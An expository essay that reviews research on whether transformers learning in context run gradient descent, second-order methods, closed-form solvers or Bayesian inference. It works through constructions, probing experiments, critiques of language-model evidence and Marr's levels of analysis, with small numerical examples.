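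Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, kept ordinary softmax attention and built their algorithms from four operations: moving numbers between positions, multiplying, dividing, and adding scaled quantities. One transformer layer can perform any of the four. Their first construction takes a gradient step on the ridge regression objective for a single example. The number of layers it needs doesn't depend on the number of inputs $d$, but the hidden size (the length of the vector at each position) grows in proportion to $d$ because the network now has to store $w$ explicitly.

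The second construction computes the ridge answer exactly. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the outputs, the answer is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The difficult part is inverting a $d \times d$ matrix. Each example adds only a simple "rank-one" term $xx^\top$ to the matrix, though, and for such a change the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

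$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x} .$$

The formula only requires division by a single number, which a transformer can do. With one input and $\lambda = 1$, the inverse starts at 1. The example with $x = 1$ lowers it to 1/2, and the one with $x = 2$ lowers it to 1/6. Multiplying by $\sum x_i y_i = 8$ gives 8/6, the ridge answer. Each update again takes a constant number of layers, but the hidden size has to grow with $d^2$ because the network carries a whole matrix, which for 20 inputs is on the order of 400 numbers instead of 20.

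If the coefficients have a Gaussian prior and the noise is Gaussian, the running inverse is proportional to the posterior covariance, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. A network that followed this construction would be solving a regression in closed form and updating a posterior with the same operations.

### What training finds in a single layer

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and a network that can run gradient descent can also run many other procedures. Akyürek and colleagues describe their results as upper bounds on what a network needs in order to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Their gradient step takes nine operations in sequence. At one layer per operation, one pass through 40 examples would take 360 layers. The main network they trained on prompts of that length had 16,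 so it didn't learn that sequence of operations.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that researchers have confused two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there are weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the equivalence holds for whatever weights pretraining on natural text produces. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second.

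Von Oswald and colleagues did look at trained weights, though not ones trained on natural text. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples, and compared it with their construction at its best step size. The two made nearly identical predictions on 10,000 new tasks. Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so they also compared the weights. After a rescaling that doesn't affect what the layer computes, the trained weights matched the constructed ones closely enough that a layer with the average of the two had the same loss. Averaging the weights of two unrelated solutions would normally produce a layer that performs badly. The trained layer and gradient descent also deteriorated in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

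Two theoretical results explain this match and also make it less surprising. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that on linear regression data the lowest loss a single layer of linear attention can reach is that of one gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, extended the picture to inputs that vary on different scales. There the best layer performs a preconditioned step, which means that it multiplies the gradient by a matrix and so moves further in some directions than in others. In suitable coordinates, where input $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, the multiplier for that input is

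$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k} .$$

For two input directions with variances of 100 and 1, and 20 examples, the multipliers are about 0.009 and 0.16. With unlimited examples they would be 0.01 and 1. Having only 20 examples therefore barely lowers the first multiplier but cuts the second to about a sixth. Training sets these multipliers based on the pretraining distribution and fixes them in the weights, so the layer applies the same ones to every prompt.

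A single layer of linear attention can do little except add up products of inputs and outputs and multiply the sum by a fixed matrix, so training had few alternatives to gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for deeper networks. With $L$ layers, certain critical points of the training loss correspond to $L$ preconditioned steps of gradient descent. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss is flat in every direction, which need not be the minimum. In their experiments with three layers, training did reach weights of the predicted form, with a loss close to zero.

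More recent work brings softmax back. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study classification, where each $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and one can combine an example into $z_i = y_i x_i$. With the loss $\sum_i e^{-w \cdot z_i}$, dividing the gradient by the loss itself gives the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{-w \cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-w \cdot z_j}} .$$

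The $a_i$ are proportions of the kind that softmax attention computes, so one ordinary attention layer can perform the step exactly. Zhang and Cao also prove that training reaches such a layer, but they train it to reproduce the result of a gradient step and then build a deep network by applying the trained layer repeatedly. Their theorem therefore does not show what a network would learn from the examples and their labels alone.

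### What agreement of outputs can and cannot show

A network with many layers could run any of several algorithms that give the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on regression with eight inputs and up to 40 examples, then compared its predictions with those of textbook methods. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference from ordinary least squares, divided by the number of inputs, was below 0.01. A single gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and averaging over the nearest neighbours all matched the network's predictions less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the smallest set, which is also the ordinary least squares solution.

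They then added noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior on the coefficients has variance $\tau^2$, the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. At every noise level and prior variance they tried, that penalty gave the best match to the network. On noiseless data, one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though not very close; networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression; and those with eight or more matched least squares.

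Akyürek and colleagues call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions", but least squares and ridge regression are solutions that different algorithms can reach. Gradient descent from zero, if it runs long enough, ends at the smallest coefficients that fit, and so does solving the equations directly. Gradient descent that stops early lands near a ridge solution. Their comparison included only a single step and a single pass of gradient descent, so a network that took four or five steps could well have appeared under "ridge". They knew that matching outputs didn't identify the algorithm, so they placed the output comparisons at Marr's computational level and looked for evidence about the algorithm in the activations.

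### Decoding intermediate quantities

Akyürek and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a second, small network, called a probe, to recover some quantity from the activations at a given layer. In a network trained on four inputs, they looked for the vector $X^\top y$, which is the sum of the products of inputs and outputs, and for the least-squares coefficients $w$. They could recover $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and $w$ from about layer 12. Both of their constructions compute the two quantities in the same order.

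A flexible probe may do part of the calculation itself, so the experiment included a control network whose tasks all had the same coefficients, which left it nothing to learn from the prompt. The same probes recovered $X^\top y$ much less well from this network. The original network therefore seems to compute something like $X^\top y$ and $w$ because its task requires them. However, probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network stores these quantities in a less direct form than the constructions do.

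These two quantities hardly separate the candidates, because the first step of gradient descent from zero is a multiple of $X^\top y$, and the closed-form solution also contains $X^\top y$. Better quantities to look for would be the inverse matrix, which only some methods build up, or the residuals $y_i - w \cdot x_i$, which von Oswald and colleagues' layers write into the example positions. Another test is to overwrite a decoded $w$ with a different value. The prediction should change by the corresponding amount if the network uses $w$, and not at all if $w$ is a by-product.

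### Comparing layers with iterations

Procedures that reach the same answer can get there at different speeds. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper linear networks generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A modified version, which they call GD++, described them better. Alongside each step it transforms the inputs,

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j ,$$

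where the columns of $X$ are now the inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. With separately tuned settings for each layer, GD++ matched a five-layer network almost perfectly in its predictions. The weights were another matter, because averaging trained and constructed weights, which had worked for one layer, now raised the loss.

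Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that gradient descent was the wrong comparison altogether. Their candidate was an iterative form of Newton's method, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ and reads off the coefficients from it:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M, \qquad w = M X^\top y .$$

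For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), $S$ is 5 and the right answer is $w = 1.6$. If both methods start from an estimate of 0.8, they proceed as follows.

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 1.594 |
| Fifth | 1.55 | 1.59998 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Newton's method squares it, with the error measured as a fraction of the answer. Gradient descent also reaches every value in the Newton column, at its first, second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth steps. The same holds with more inputs whenever $M$ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. We therefore can't tell which method produced a single prediction by looking at it alone, but we can tell from how much the error shrinks per layer.

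Fu and colleagues measured that progress in a 12-layer transformer trained on tasks with 20 inputs and up to 40 noiseless examples. They fitted a new output stage to each layer to get a prediction from every depth. For each prediction, they found the number of Newton or gradient steps that produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

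A second experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, because a step small enough for the steep directions is far too small for the shallow ones. The transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number as with evenly spread inputs. Fu and colleagues drew new directions for every prompt, so the network had to adapt to each prompt's data, and a fixed preconditioner like the one in Ahn and colleagues' single layer would not have helped.

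They also give a construction that performs $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, using three of the extra layers for setup and five to read out the answer. Although $M$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, the hidden size only needs to be proportional to $d$, because position $j$ stores only the product $M x_j$. A probe for the whole matrix at one position would therefore miss it.

This is good evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, at least for these networks. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that their transformer runs it. BFGS, another fast method, also kept pace with the layers, so they conclude only that the network approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They also note later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches similar speeds by approximating the inverse implicitly.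 Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as gradient descent. The comparison uses only each layer's predictions, so it constrains the sequence of answers but doesn't identify the quantities that the layers store.

### Weighing hypotheses explicitly

A transformer might also follow the Bayesian formula literally and reweight a set of candidate tasks with each example. For the bag of coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, every head multiplies the odds of the 80% coin by 4 and every tail divides them by 4. Attention could add up this evidence across the tosses, and a later layer could turn the total into a probability. After three heads and one tail, the odds are 16 to 1. Because the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, a network could compute them from the number 2 alone, and one could equally well call that number a posterior or a count.

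Hidden Markov models offer a better test, because a simple count usually isn't enough for them. An observer who knows the model but can't see its state can assign a probability to each hidden state and update these probabilities with every token. Together the probabilities make up the observer's belief, which for three hidden states is a point in a triangle. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the tokens of a three-state process whose possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle and recovered the fractal.

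Shai and colleagues also tested whether the map had merely recovered the next-token probabilities in another form. They used a process in which some different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The activations still distinguished these beliefs, though only when the researchers combined activations from several layers. A match in predictions could not have established this. However, the experiment tested a somewhat different ability from in-context learning. The hidden Markov model was the same in every sequence, so the network had to keep track of where it was in a familiar process, not find out which task had generated its prompt.

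In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", the task does change with every sequence. They compare predictions with the exact answer and also name three operations that inference can require: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored item by its content. To isolate retrieval, they showed networks 16 pairs of symbols and then asked for the partners of three of the symbols. A transformer got all of them right after 12 passes through the training data. Mamba reached 97.8% after 30, and an LSTM stayed at chance, 0.5%. Networks that perform equally well on one task can thus differ on another that requires an operation one of them lacks.

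In transformers, Agarwal and colleagues found that the vectors attention uses to compute its scores point along nearly perpendicular axes, and that the content it moves lies on a low-dimensional surface ordered by the entropy of the posterior. In Mamba, the last layer's activations on hidden Markov models formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. They interpret this geometry as the network's representation of its beliefs. The evidence is suggestive, but when the task is to learn a one-to-one mapping, the entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so ordering by entropy is the same as ordering by count. The five clusters show that the network separates the hidden states, but not that it represents a full set of probabilities over them.

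### Closed-form solvers

Work from 2026 has reopened the question even for the simplest regression tasks. In two papers, Katsuyuki Hagiwara argues that it is still unclear whether trained transformers acquire gradient descent, and looks for an exact solver instead. The task is to fit a line with an intercept and a slope to 50 points. The least-squares prediction at a new point $u$ is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x}) ,$$

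where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the outputs. Attention can multiply and add, but this formula needs a division. Transformers usually contain one in their layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by dividing it by its own standard deviation. If a layer arranges its numbers so that this standard deviation is proportional to $V$, the normalisation carries out the division.

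Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained a network with two layers and vectors of only four numbers, ten times from different starting points. In two runs, the quantity by which the network divided had a correlation above 0.9 with $V$. In one of these two, the network still drew almost the same line after Hagiwara set every output weight to zero except the one that the construction singles out. But the run with the smallest prediction error had a correlation of only 0.51, so it probably used some other method.

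In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, Hagiwara (2026) improved the construction and again found correlations above 0.9 in two of ten runs. The transformer from the best run had an average squared error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had an error of 0.000061, so the transformer's outputs alone could hardly have ruled out gradient descent. Its size makes gradient descent less likely, since the construction in the earlier of the two papers needs three layers for just two gradient steps.

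Both papers trained the network directly on the least-squares answer and penalised large weights to make the solution easier to read, so they don't show what ordinary training would produce. Their most interesting result may be that several runs with low correlations predicted about as well as those that seemed to use the formula. The same architecture, trained the same way on the same kind of task, can apparently learn different procedures depending on its starting weights. If so, there may be no general answer to which algorithm a transformer uses, even for fitting straight lines.

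Hagiwara's doubt that transformers run gradient descent goes too far for a single layer of linear attention, where both the weights and the theory support the gradient descent account. The doubt seems fair for networks of several layers.

### Doubts about large language models

All of these networks were trained on regression problems or artificial sequences. Dai and colleagues made the boldest claim about language models. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which engineers continue to train the model's own weights on the examples, and reported that the two change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Von Oswald and colleagues made a different claim, that gradient descent fits a small regression inside the activations.

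Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters and added a missing control, a model with random weights. They measured whether putting examples in the prompt changes each attention layer's output in the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Across five datasets, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17, and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18. An untrained model can't learn in context, so its similarity must have another source. They also found that the original measure could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. A second measure, based on attention scores, was higher for the trained model on some datasets (most clearly on one, at 0.31 to 0.05) but not on others.

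They also point out that during in-context learning a layer receives information only from the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer depends on the error at the top of the network and thus on all the layers above. When they replaced fine-tuning with a version that updates each layer using only what is available at that depth, the average similarity on the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

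Shen and colleagues make a different argument, based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the errors of all the examples, so their order can't matter. But when Shen's team prompted LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. They conclude that in-context learning in such models is probably not gradient descent.

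That rules out an exact equivalence with whole-batch gradient descent, but not with close variants of it. If attention can't reach later positions, as in most language models, even von Oswald and colleagues' layers depend on order, because they compute the first example's leftover without access to the second example. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) in that order, two such layers predict 3.78 for an input of 3. In the reverse order they predict 3.84, compared with 3.6 for whole-batch gradient descent.

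Shen and colleagues' objection to the constructed weights has a similar limit. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the weight matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's real matrices are far denser. However, only certain products of these matrices affect what a layer computes, and many denser matrices have the same products. Shen and colleagues' direct comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning is a stronger objection. They gave LLaMA-7B the same examples either in the prompt or by fine-tuning all or part of the model on them. The two methods changed its output probabilities differently, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples.

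These results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself while reading a prompt, but little evidence against the possibility that it fits a smaller model within its activations. To test that possibility, a researcher would need to know which smaller model to look for and what error it minimises. The designer of a regression experiment chooses both, but a prompt about Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities specifies neither.

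## Do the two accounts answer different questions?

Some researchers think the two accounts of in-context learning are related like the claims that a cash register adds and that it carries digits, so that a model could do Bayesian inference by means of gradient descent. Their argument has four premises:

1. The Bayesian account is about the problem a model has to solve, which is to continue a prompt without knowing its latent task, and about the ideal solution, the posterior predictive.
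2. The learned-algorithm account is about the procedure that the model's layers carry out on the examples.
3. A claim about a problem and its ideal solution is compatible with a claim about a procedure if the procedure comes reasonably close to that solution.
4. The procedures in a model's layers do come reasonably close to the posterior predictive.

Both accounts can therefore be true of the same model. The fourth premise is an empirical claim that researchers have to check for each network. A cash register that failed to carry would still follow a procedure, but it wouldn't add. The first two premises interpret the accounts, and they are less secure than they look because researchers use "Bayesian", "gradient descent" and "computational level" in more than one sense.

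### From minds to language models

The argument began in psychology. The success of neural networks seemed to threaten Bayesian models of human thinking, since a network contains no list of hypotheses and no explicit prior. Defenders of the Bayesian models replied that these models describe the ideal solution to a problem of inference, while networks describe processes that approximate it. They cited results about how networks train to show that the two descriptions are compatible. For example, shrinking a network's weights slightly after each training step has much the same effect as a Gaussian prior over the weights.

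Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the same division to language models. At the computational level, they define the problem a model solves by its training objective. Since a model learns to predict text, they expect it to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. This explanation refers to the objective and the training text, and would hold for many different procedures inside the model.

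Ku and colleagues consider Bayesian models useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because its departures from the ideal show what needs explaining at the lower levels. Feder and Urbanke take a similar position on in-context learning and use the Bayesian predictor as a reference for measuring a trained network, without assuming that the network matches it. This use of the Bayesian predictor can't conflict with the gradient descent account, but only because it involves no claim about the model. The reconciling argument is more ambitious, since it allows the Bayesian account to be true of the model's behavior.

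Ku and colleagues discuss in-context learning only in passing. They list Xie and colleagues' theory among the links between language models and Bayesian inference, and mention *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) as a Bayesian analysis of when models learn in context. At the implementation level, they mention induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* goes slightly further, offering a Bayesian reading in which the trained weights represent a probability distribution over tasks and that distribution is conditioned on the context.

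Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, made the argument for in-context learning specifically. They asked why small transformers would resemble gradient descent if Bayesian prediction is optimal. They hypothesized that gradient descent may be the closest approximation to Bayesian inference that a network of limited capacity can implement.

This hypothesis follows from results in the earlier sections when the network is a single layer of linear attention. Wakayama and Suzuki's decomposition of squared error implies that, of the functions a network can compute, the one with the lowest loss is also the closest to the Bayesian prediction. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved that for a single layer of linear attention on linear regression data, this function is one step of gradient descent. The gradient step is therefore the best approximation to the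 Bayesian prediction that this network can compute, though it may still be a poor one. The hypothesis is open for deeper networks, and Fu and colleagues' experiments suggest that such networks can do better than plain gradient descent.

### One target and three procedures

A regression with a single coefficient $w$ shows how the argument is supposed to work. Suppose $w$ comes from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each output is $wx$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) from the earlier examples. The posterior for $w$ is then Gaussian with variance 1/6 and mean

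$$\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + 1} = \frac{8}{6} \approx 1.333 .$$

For a new input of 3, the best single prediction is 4. This is the target output, and a network could compute it in several ways.

One way is to apply Bayes' rule to one example at a time, using the posterior after each example as the prior for the next. The precision (one divided by the variance) starts at 1 and grows by $x^2$ with each example. The new estimate is the old precision times the old estimate, plus $xy$, all divided by the new precision. The pair (1, 2) gives $(1 \times 0 + 2)/2 = 1$, and the pair (2, 3) then gives $(2 \times 1 + 6)/6 = 1.333$.

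Another way is gradient descent on the penalised loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 2w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 ,$$

whose slope is $6w - 8$. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves $w$ to $w - 0.1(6w - 8)$, which leaves 40% of the remaining distance to 1.333.

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is 6 everywhere on this loss. From $w = 0$ it therefore moves straight to $8/6$. (The iterative version that Fu and colleagues compared with transformers would need several rounds.)

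| Step | One example at a time | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.12 | |
| 3 | | 1.248 | |
| 4 | | 1.299 | |

The three procedures reach the same final prediction if gradient descent runs long enough, but their intermediate predictions differ. If the examples came in the opposite order, updating on one example at a time would give an intermediate prediction of 1.2 instead of 1, while gradient descent on both examples together would still begin with 0.8.

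Whether a procedure comes "reasonably close" to the ideal solution also depends on the loss. Under squared error, the ideal solution in this example is a single number, which all three procedures can supply, but under the log loss used to train language models it is a whole distribution. For an input of 3, that distribution has mean 4 and variance 2.5, of which 1 comes from the noise and 1.5 from uncertainty about $w$. Updating one example at a time keeps track of that uncertainty, but gradient descent on $w$ doesn't. A predictor with the right mean but a variance of 1, which allows only for the noise, would have an average log loss 0.29 nats higher than the ideal solution's (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

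Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer on a regression with three coefficients, showed it six noisy examples, and had it assign probabilities to 41 intervals of possible outputs. On average, its predictions were within 0.034 nats of the exact posterior predictive. A network that does this must also determine the spread of its predictions, so gradient descent on the coefficients could be at most part of its procedure. Whether a given algorithm approximates the Bayesian solution depends on how much of that solution the loss requires.

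### Three meanings of "computational level"

The reconciling argument assigns the Bayesian account to the computational level, but researchers in this field use that term in three ways.

In some papers, the computational level is the function from inputs to outputs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) defines it as a mathematical description of a system's goal, stated as the desired transformation of inputs into outputs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents a transformer that completes templates of meaningless symbols and describes it at three levels, following Hamrick and Mohamed's advice to use Marr's framework. The top level, called the "functional level", contains only the rule for completing a template. The two levels below it contain a program of symbolic rules, a lower-level program for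 an abstract machine, and the transformer's weight matrices.

In the regression example, the formula $\sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + 1)$ is a description of this kind. It gives the right answer for every prompt, but it describes ridge regression with a penalty of 1 equally well, so calling the function Bayesian adds nothing to the description.

Ku and colleagues keep Marr's fuller meaning, which includes the reason for computing that function. On this reading, the Bayesian account explains the 1 in the denominator, which is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. If the coefficients in training had come from a prior with variance 4, the penalty would be 1/4 and the ideal answer would rise to about 1.52. Someone who knew only the original formula would have no reason to expect this change.

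Panwar and colleagues tested a prediction of this sort with functions made of waves of up to ten frequencies. When every training function used the whole range of frequencies, the transformer showed no preference for low ones after seeing a few examples. When low frequencies were more common in training, it preferred them until it had seen enough examples to identify the function. When high frequencies were more common, it preferred those instead. The same architecture learned different preferences because the pretraining distributions differed.

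Akyürek and colleagues use "computational level" in a third sense. They aim to explain in-context learning at this level by identifying the kind of algorithm that a model's behaviour matches. They do this by comparing only predictions, so "one step of gradient descent" here refers to a function. With a step size of 0.1 and the two examples above, this function predicts 2.4 for an input of 3. The posterior mean predicts 4, so a network's output can't be close to both.

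The two accounts can contradict each other when both describe behaviour, as they do for shallow networks. The predictions of one-layer networks, for example, were closer to those of a single gradient step than to the ideal least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that in-context learning does not always produce the prediction with the lowest expected error.

Panwar and colleagues' hypothesis can reconcile the accounts even here, but only by changing the Bayesian account's claim from "the model's predictions are nearly Bayesian" to "they are as nearly Bayesian as the network's capacity allows." In Anderson's terms, this brings back the computational limits that the ideal-predictor proof left out. The revised claim is harder to test because a researcher has to know the best possible prediction within those limits. The theorem for one layer of linear attention gives that prediction,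 but nobody has worked it out for most networks.

### The training process and the trained model

Marr's levels can apply to any system that processes information, so one has to say which system is under discussion. When Hamrick and Mohamed applied the levels to DQN, they were analysing the method that trains the network, and the network itself was only part of the implementation. Davies and Khakzar object that such an analysis leaves out what the trained network represents and which algorithm it has learned. A language model allows both analyses:

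| Level | Training process | Trained model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights with a low average loss on the training text | Predict how the prompt continues when the latent task is unknown |
| Algorithmic | Gradient descent on the weights | The procedure that the layers carry out on the examples |
| Implementation | The transformer architecture and the training software | The particular weights and attention heads |

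So "gradient descent" can refer to either column. A model trained with gradient descent does not necessarily apply it to the examples in a prompt, and a model trained by some other method might still take gradient steps in context.

"Bayesian" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that training approximates a posterior over weights given the training text, or that the trained model approximates a posterior predictive over latent tasks given the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly limit their claim to the second meaning. Much of the general evidence that neural networks are compatible with Bayesian inference, such as the link between shrinking weights and a Gaussian prior, concerns the training process. Panwar and colleagues support their hypothesis partly with evidence of this kind, citing a finding that training many deep networks by gradient descent leads to solutions that correlate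 closely with a Bayesian predictor. This makes it plausible that gradient descent and Bayesian inference agree in general, but it isn't evidence about what a transformer's layers do with the examples in a prompt.

The proof about the ideal predictor connects the two analyses by showing that, if training succeeds perfectly, the model gives the posterior predictive for prompts from the pretraining distribution. Ku and colleagues rely on a similar connection when they infer the finished model's behaviour from the training objective. This inference is reasonable only to the extent that training succeeded. The model doesn't have to represent the loss or optimise for it while processing a prompt, just as a cash register doesn't represent the shopkeeper's reasons for wanting a sum.

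*Whither symbols* describes a case where the two accounts are compatible. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In one version, training produces a set of starting weights, and a few steps of ordinary gradient descent then adapt them to each new task. The starting weights act like a prior, because they determine which solutions the network reaches easily from little data. Engineers run the gradient steps themselves, so the procedure is known to be gradient descent, and the Bayesian interpretation doesn't compete with that description. In the other version, in-context learning, the weights stay fixed. If von Oswald and colleagues are right, the fixed network does something similar to gradient descent in its activations, and the two accounts would be compatible here too.

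The level to which gradient descent belongs can also depend on the system being analyzed. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that one can "zoom" in on a component and apply all three levels to it. For a whole transformer, gradient descent is a possible procedure for solving regression problems. But for one attention layer in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the task is to take a gradient step, and the procedure is to form a weighted sum of the examples' outputs.

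### Where the accounts still compete

Even if the Bayesian account and the learned-algorithm account belong to different levels, each includes theories that compete with one another. Suppose the pretraining distribution in the regression example had contained only two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, in equal numbers. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) favour $w = 2$ by odds of about 1.65 to 1, which gives a posterior mean of 1.62 and a prediction of 4.87 for an input of 3. The Gaussian prior gave a prediction of 4. Both predictors are Bayesian, but a model can't match both. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on few regression tasks matched a predictor whose prior contained just those tasks, while transformers trained on very many matched one with a Gaussian prior. Calling a model Bayesian therefore doesn't fully describe even what it computes, because that also depends on the prior.

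Researchers sometimes describe this kind of disagreement as one about algorithms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the one before. It describes the behaviour of transformers using four "algorithms", which all implement the Bayes-optimal predictor. They differ in their prior over chains and in whether they use the frequency of each state in the sequence or of each pair of neighbouring states.

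In the sequence ABABAB, A and B each appear three times. A predictor that counts only single states therefore assigns them equal probability of coming next, if its prior favours neither. A predictor that counts pairs predicts A, because A has followed B every time. The two predictors give different outputs for the same input, so in Marr's terms they differ in what function they compute as well as in how they compute it. By contrast, the three procedures in the regression example differ only in how they reach the same answer.

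Within the learned-algorithm account, gradient descent, Newton's method and direct solutions are rival candidates. Von Oswald and colleagues contrast their proposal with associative memory and copying by induction heads, and allow that gradient descent may be only one of many methods behind in-context learning. All of these alternatives are procedures, which fits the view that their account answers a question about how in-context learning is carried out. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) is also consistent with this view. It uses a Bayesian framework, with constraints on what the network can compute, and argues that depth allows much richer algorithms than preconditioned gradient descent. One can therefore accept a Bayesian description of the problem and still reject gradient descent as the procedure.

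Conflict between the two accounts returns when someone uses a Bayesian result to reject a claim about steps. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on regressions with ten inputs. The first coefficient was 3 in half of the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the rest came from a Gaussian distribution. The ideal prediction is an average over the two families,

$$\hat{y} = \beta_A \hat{y}_A + \beta_B \hat{y}_B ,$$

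where $\hat{y}_A$ and $\hat{y}_B$ are the best predictions within each family, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the posterior probabilities of the families. The transformer's errors matched those of this average almost exactly at every prompt length, and so did the coefficients implied by its predictions. Panwar and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that a model first recognises the task and then solves it. They also offered it as an alternative to a proposal by Bai and colleagues, who had suggested that a transformer can run several statistical procedures and select one that suits the examples.

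The result does count against a model that simply picks a family. Before any examples arrive, the average puts the first coefficient at 0, while a model that picks would guess 3 or −3. If the first input is 1, that coefficient adds 9 to the average's squared error. For a model that picks, it adds 0 when the model is right and 36 when it is wrong, or 18 on average. But a network could also estimate $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ in its early layers, solve the regression separately for each family, and combine the answers at the end. Recognising the task would then be a distinct step, and the output would still match the formula exactly. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated their transformers as black boxes, so their evidence can't exclude this.

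Agarwal and colleagues define "Bayesian" by the function a network computes, but they also claim that the transformer takes specific steps, eliminating hypotheses layer by layer. In the task with one-to-one mappings of symbols, removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. In deeper layers, attention concentrated on the candidates still consistent with the evidence. The effect of removing layers is weak support for elimination, since a network that took one gradient step per layer would also do worse if it lost a layer. The narrowing of attention is better evidence because it resembles the successive exclusion of hypotheses.

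If "Bayesian" means a procedure like this, the reconciling argument no longer applies, because its first premise is false. The Bayesian account answers the same question as the learned-algorithm account, and the two can disagree about the same layer of the same network. In the regression with one coefficient, literal updating predicts that after using only the first example, the network holds an estimate of 1 and an uncertainty of 1/2. Gradient descent predicts that after the first step, the network holds an estimate of 0.8, based on both examples, and no record of uncertainty.

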